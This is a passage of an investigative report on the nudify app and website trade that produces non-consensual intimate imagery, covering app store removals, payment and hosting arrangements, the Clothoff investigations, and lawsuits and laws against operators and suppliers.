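AI Forensics also found more than 84,000 ads in Meta's ad library since January 2026 that matched the network's wording and other features. That is over seven times the 11,336 ads that Indicator found between February and September. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Indicator looked for ads for nudify websites, while AI Forensics looked for ads that fitted one app network's pattern. Some of the matches could be wrong, but unless most are, the earlier audits missed a large part of the nudify advertising on Meta. Meta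 told Wired that it had acted against about 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets connected to the network's web addresses, and had stopped 209 apps from advertising.

The investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. Gangwar writes that the company reportedly erased its connection to the apps after being contacted. The erasure looks suspicious but doesn't establish who owned the whole network or received the money.

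### Removals and Apple's new rules

Apple and Google have removed many apps after outsiders reported them. After TTP's January study, Google removed 31 apps. Apple told CNBC it had removed 28, though TTP counted 27. In April, Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven. Apple removed another 19 in November, after Wired gave it web addresses connected to the AI Forensics network. Google had removed most of the network's apps before Wired contacted it.

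Removing an app from a store does not remove it from phones. In October, TTP found that apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google had taken them down. Changes by the developer can reach existing users too, and some developers made them. In January, the Polish maker of a dress-up app replied to TTP and released an Android update the same day that was meant to block nude images. Another app produced a nude video in January but rejected a similar request in March.

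Apple changed its rules on 16 October 2026, three days after TTP asked it to comment on the teenage accounts. The new guidelines prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tighten the ban on hidden features. Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this requirement could explain why only 59% of the Android apps in their study made all four nude swaps, compared with 80% of the Apple apps. The explanation is plausible but untested, and their search may instead have found a different mix of apps in each store. Apple's new rule will probably have little effect on ordinary face-swap apps unless Apple's reviewers start testing them with nude images.

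### Do the stores have a good excuse?

Apple told Wired that the apps in the network "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers had later replaced the web content with pornography. The defence is largely convincing for this network, because Bouchaud's findings support it and a review before publication cannot catch later changes to a web page. Apple could still recheck apps after approval, particularly those that load their main features from a website.

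The defence is much weaker for the apps in the other studies. TTP found many of them by searching the stores for obvious words, and some had sexual templates on their home screens. Apple had sold ads for a few. A face-swap app with no nudity filter doesn't need a feature switched on after approval, so a reviewer could have found the problem with two test images. Some developers in TTP's studies may have added features later, but nobody has shown that most did.

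TTP argues that money may explain the stores' lack of vigilance. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases and also earn money from store ads. Even at the full 30%, their combined commission on the apps in the January study would be about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes. Apple and Google are two of the world's largest companies, and it is hard to believe that either would knowingly protect nudify apps for that amount. Neither company answered TTP's question in April about what it does with the revenue.

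The general editing apps are worth far more. The same calculation for the October apps gives up to $1.2 billion, nearly all of which might come from harmless uses. Banning every editor without a reliable filter could put some of that income at risk, and testing them all would cost money. The stores therefore have more reason to hesitate to ban general apps than to ban openly labelled nudify apps, but there is no direct evidence that this has influenced their decisions.

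US law puts little pressure on Apple and Google to act. Daffalla and colleagues explain that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects the stores from liability for what people do with the apps. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove synthetic NCII within 48 hours of a complaint, but it applies to services where people share the images, and probably not to stores that only distribute the apps. Suing the developers would also be difficult, since only three of the 70 Android apps in the face-swap tests came from developers based in the United States.

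## Payments, sign-in, hosting and the people behind the sites

Apple and Google collect payments for the apps in their stores. A nudify website has to find its own way to charge customers, and most large payment companies ban this kind of business.

### Prices and revenue

In 2023 Lakatos found prices from $1.99 for one credit to $299 for a package with API access, which lets another website or program send photos to the service automatically. By 2026, according to ISD, sites typically gave away one to five images, then charged 10 to 50 cents per image. Bundles of credits started at $9.99, and monthly subscriptions cost $9.99 to $19.99.

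ISD attributes the fall in prices to the trade's rapid growth. The price comparison is rough because a credit has no fixed value. One bundle offered 500 credits for $9.99, or 2 cents each, so an image probably cost several credits. ISD also gives $1 as the lowest price for a picture, which is hard to reconcile with its price list.

Lakatos and Indicator used their 2025 review of 85 sites to estimate the trade's revenue at about $36 million a year, excluding sales on Telegram, according to the online magazine Thred. They believe it is the first such estimate. The sites have 18.5 million visitors a month, so this works out to about 16 cents per visitor, roughly what they would earn if one visitor in 60 bought a $10 bundle. The figure is believable for a trade that gives away its first images, but operators don't publish accounts, so anyone estimating revenue from outside has to assume how many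 visitors pay. One service says it has paid affiliates $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40%. That claim is unverified, but it would imply at least $6.5 million in sales through affiliates alone.

### How customers pay

ISD scanned its 181 sites for the names, logos and code of payment companies. It found Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. These counts don't show that the companies were processing payments. A site can display a logo to look trustworthy without having an account, and old code can stay on a site after its account has closed. Of the 27 Stripe detections, 25 were mentions on the page and two were scripts. Some Square detections could be the ordinary word "square", which an image site might use to describe a picture's shape. ISD did not check whether the sites could take these payments, and it found no evidence that the payment companies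 knew about them.

ISD then followed the checkout process on 28 of the busier sites and found that card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer enters card details on what looks like a normal checkout page, and the intermediary takes the money and pays the operator in cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may therefore see only a payment to a cryptocurrency business, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the nudify site and cut it off. In 2025, Lakatos found a similar arrangement on some of the 85 sites, which took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

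Other customers pay in cryptocurrency themselves. ISD's scan found references to it on 24 sites, 20 of which displayed a wallet address, the equivalent of an account number. A wallet address is better evidence than a logo because money sent to it reaches whoever controls the wallet. The number of sites is probably higher, since some processors create a new address for every sale, and an automated scan cannot find those.

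At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's own currency, and many Telegram bots accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's App Store or Google Play and then spend them on images. Apple and Google handle only the purchase of Stars, so they may have no way to tell which Stars will pay for synthetic NCII. Telegram is in a better position to stop these sales because it runs both the currency and the platform that hosts the bots.

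One site with more than a million visitors a month also recruits people to collect payments through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Revolut. It advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The transfers probably appear on these apps as ordinary payments between individuals.

### Sign-in and hosting

Many nudify sites offer single sign-on, which lets visitors log in with an existing Google account instead of creating a new one. Lakatos found Google's version on 53 of the 85 sites. It saves time, and a familiar button may also make the site seem safer. To offer it, a developer normally has to register with Google, which can cancel the registration. At the end of 2025, months after Lakatos's findings came out, Indicator still found Google's login on six of the ten leading sites it was tracking.

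Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the 85 sites. Cloudflare's main service sits between a website and its visitors, delivering pages quickly and blocking floods of hostile traffic. The sites in ISD's larger sample also relied heavily on a few companies.

| Company | What it provides | Sites out of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | content delivery and protection from attacks | 104 |
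| Google | Tag Manager, which loads tracking and advertising code | 93 |
| Namecheap | registration of web addresses | 65 |
| Vercel | hosting for the pages visitors see | 28 |

ISD argues that action by a few of these companies could disrupt a large share of the trade. It adds that the companies would have to act together, because the sites use modern software that their operators can quickly move to another provider. ISD stresses that nothing suggests the companies know about their role. Not knowing is a reasonable defence for a firm with millions of customers, but a weaker one once researchers have published their findings.

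A site would probably suffer more from losing its web address than from losing Cloudflare's services or Google's login. If Cloudflare dropped a site, the operator could switch to a competitor and keep the same address. If Google withdrew its login, the site could ask for an email address instead, although some existing customers might lose access to their accounts. A new web address would break returning customers' bookmarks, and about half the visits to the ten busiest sites are direct. The site would also lose its place in search results. Namecheap may therefore have more power over its 65 sites than Cloudflare has over its 104. Even so, an operator with a Telegram channel can send customers the new address within minutes.

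### How investigators connect sites to operators

The public register of web addresses rarely shows who owns a nudify site, because 144 of the 181 sites used a privacy service to hide the owner's details. Investigators instead look for features the sites share. During its review of the 28 busier sites, ISD found at least 12 groups of sites with matching favicons, the small icons that browsers show on a tab. It also found five groups that shared a server address, five matches between contact emails, and three cases in which the terms of service named the same business. These groups can overlap, so adding them up would not give the number of operators.

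Two sites with the same support email very likely have the same operator, but a matching icon could come from a shared template. A shared server address means little if the hosting company puts thousands of unrelated customers on the same server. Ten of ISD's sites shared an address at Vercel, which hosts sites for many customers, so that match alone is weak evidence. ISD's evidence is stronger where sites match in several ways, as with nine that shared both an address and an icon. In another case, one site's pricing page sent customers to a different site.

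ISD also identified 14 companies behind sites in its sample, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in both England and Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law. It used one company to collect payments and another to provide the service. Legitimate online businesses also use foreign companies, but few would need this arrangement to sell a $10 bundle of credits. ISD concludes that evading regulation is a consistent feature of the trade.

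404 Media's *Network of AI ‘Nudify’ Sites Are a Front for Notorious Russian Hackers* describes several supposed nudify sites that were built to infect visitors' computers with software that steals passwords, rather than to sell images. The cybersecurity researchers who analysed the sites believe that Fin7, a Russian criminal group, runs them.

### The Clothoff investigations

Journalists have investigated Clothoff more thoroughly than any other service. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) connected it to Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. The four had similar page designs, and some Undress addresses led to Clothoff. Older copies of Clothoff's pages named Itai Tech Ltd, a company that also appeared on Undress and Nudify. One server hosted 35 addresses with names such as "Clothoff" and "Undress". Clothoff and DrawNudes also sent customers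 to the same Coinbase account. This is probably the strongest link, because a competitor might copy a design but would have no reason to send its customers' money to someone else.

Bellingcat found that the network used or had tried to use more than a dozen payment providers. Clothoff disguised some sales of its credits as sales of video-game products on G2A, an online marketplace. The two G2A sellers listed companies in Delaware and New Zealand. Business records and the companies' own websites connected both to the same entrepreneur, who did not reply to Bellingcat. This is good evidence that the entrepreneur was connected to the sellers, but it doesn't prove who owned Clothoff, because a merchant can collect payments for someone else's business.

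G2A suspended the sellers and said it was reporting them to the authorities. Skinsback, a site for trading video-game items, closed Clothoff's account, and Patreon removed an account that sold credits for Undress. Accounts at Stripe and PayPal also stopped working after Bellingcat contacted the companies. These companies acted quickly, but only after journalists had found the accounts. Clothoff was collecting payments through people's personal accounts in 2024, and ISD found a large site doing the same two years later.

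Clothoff's main site named an Estonian company, BS Europe OÜ. The company's owner told Bellingcat in February 2025 that Clothoff had used the name without permission and that the company had never owned the sites or taken money from their users. He also said he had helped The Guardian identify the people responsible. His denial is plausible because false claims were common in this network. A blog had published an interview with Clothoff's supposed chief executive, whose portrait appeared to be AI-generated, and a video-game site connected to the network had falsely listed an affiliate of the accounting firm EY.

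The Guardian published its own investigation later in February 2024, which linked Clothoff to a brother and sister in Belarus, according to Indicator. A lawsuit has since alleged that the siblings developed and run the service.

Der Spiegel obtained internal documents describing a large marketing plan and interviewed a whistleblower, who put Clothoff's annual budget at about $3.5 million, according to *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*. The whistleblower said that staff had become "cynical" and "obsessed with money" as what had felt like an exciting startup grew. The budget figure comes from one anonymous person. If it is right and Clothoff's sales cover its costs, its revenue would be at least a tenth of Indicator's estimate for all 85 sites.

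Clothoff told Fox News that it was "technically impossible" to use its service to make child sexual abuse material, and that it blocked attempts to make videos or images of people who had not consented. The second claim is hard to believe, because software cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it has consented. According to New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, the lawsuit against Clothoff also alleges that people used the service in September 2023 to make images of 21 girls in Spain aged 11 to 17.

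### Lawsuits against operators

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudify sites. Fortune (2024) described the case as the first of its kind and reported that the sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The defendants include Itai Tech and Sol Ecom, two companies whose names Bellingcat had found on the Clothoff network's sites.

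The first defendant to settle, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that some companies that register web addresses had helped take sites down. Chiu told Mantzarlis, in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), that by February 2026 the city had served legal papers on eight defendants and two had settled. He expected default judgments, which a court can give when a defendant does not respond, against at least three more.

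Eleven sites had shut down by then, "at least in California", in Chiu's words, so some may have blocked only users in California. A default judgment against a foreign company can also be hard to enforce. But the lawsuit did get sites taken offline and gave registrars a reason to cooperate.

The law is less settled. Legal experts warned of free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Settlements and default judgments will not resolve whether such challenges would succeed, because neither requires a court to rule on a contested free-speech defence. Chiu has since turned to the app stores as well, and in July 2026 Apple and Google received cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*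 (2026).

Victims have found it even harder to reach the operators. A 17-year-old from New Jersey first sued over the actions of a classmate who had allegedly used Clothoff on a photo of her at the beach. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that information became very difficult to get because people invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. In October 2025 she sued AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands that allegedly runs Clothoff. She wants the court to take the service offline, order the images deleted and award her compensation, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*.

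The plaintiff's lawyers in a New Jersey lawsuit over Clothoff have struggled even to find the defendants, according to TechCrunch's *New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn*. Both major app stores had removed Clothoff, but people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot. The complaint alleges that several other nudify services send their photos to Clothoff for processing. If that is true, shutting down Clothoff would disable them too, at least until they found another supplier.

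### Laws against supplying the tools

Many laws on synthetic NCII apply to the people who make or share the images. New Jersey, for example, made both a crime in 2025, punishable by prison and a fine of up to $30,000. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let victims sue anyone who generates such an image of them. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that US authorities also seized web addresses that published finished images, but not services that made them.

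The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 goes further by making it a crime to supply a nudify tool, though it is unclear whether that offence is in force yet. The change to the EU's AI Act, which was provisional in May 2026, would also cover the tools themselves. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban on nudify services, arguing that they serve "no good purpose". Cassie Coccaro of Thorn, one of the signatories, said the charity rarely supports banning a technology outright.

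A law against supply has a practical advantage over laws against making or sharing images, because prosecutors would not have to prove which site produced a particular picture. Chiu says that is almost impossible for victims to establish. Prosecutors would still need a defendant they could bring to court. The obvious place for British authorities to start is the busy site with an English company, but its operator could close that company and keep the one in Belize.
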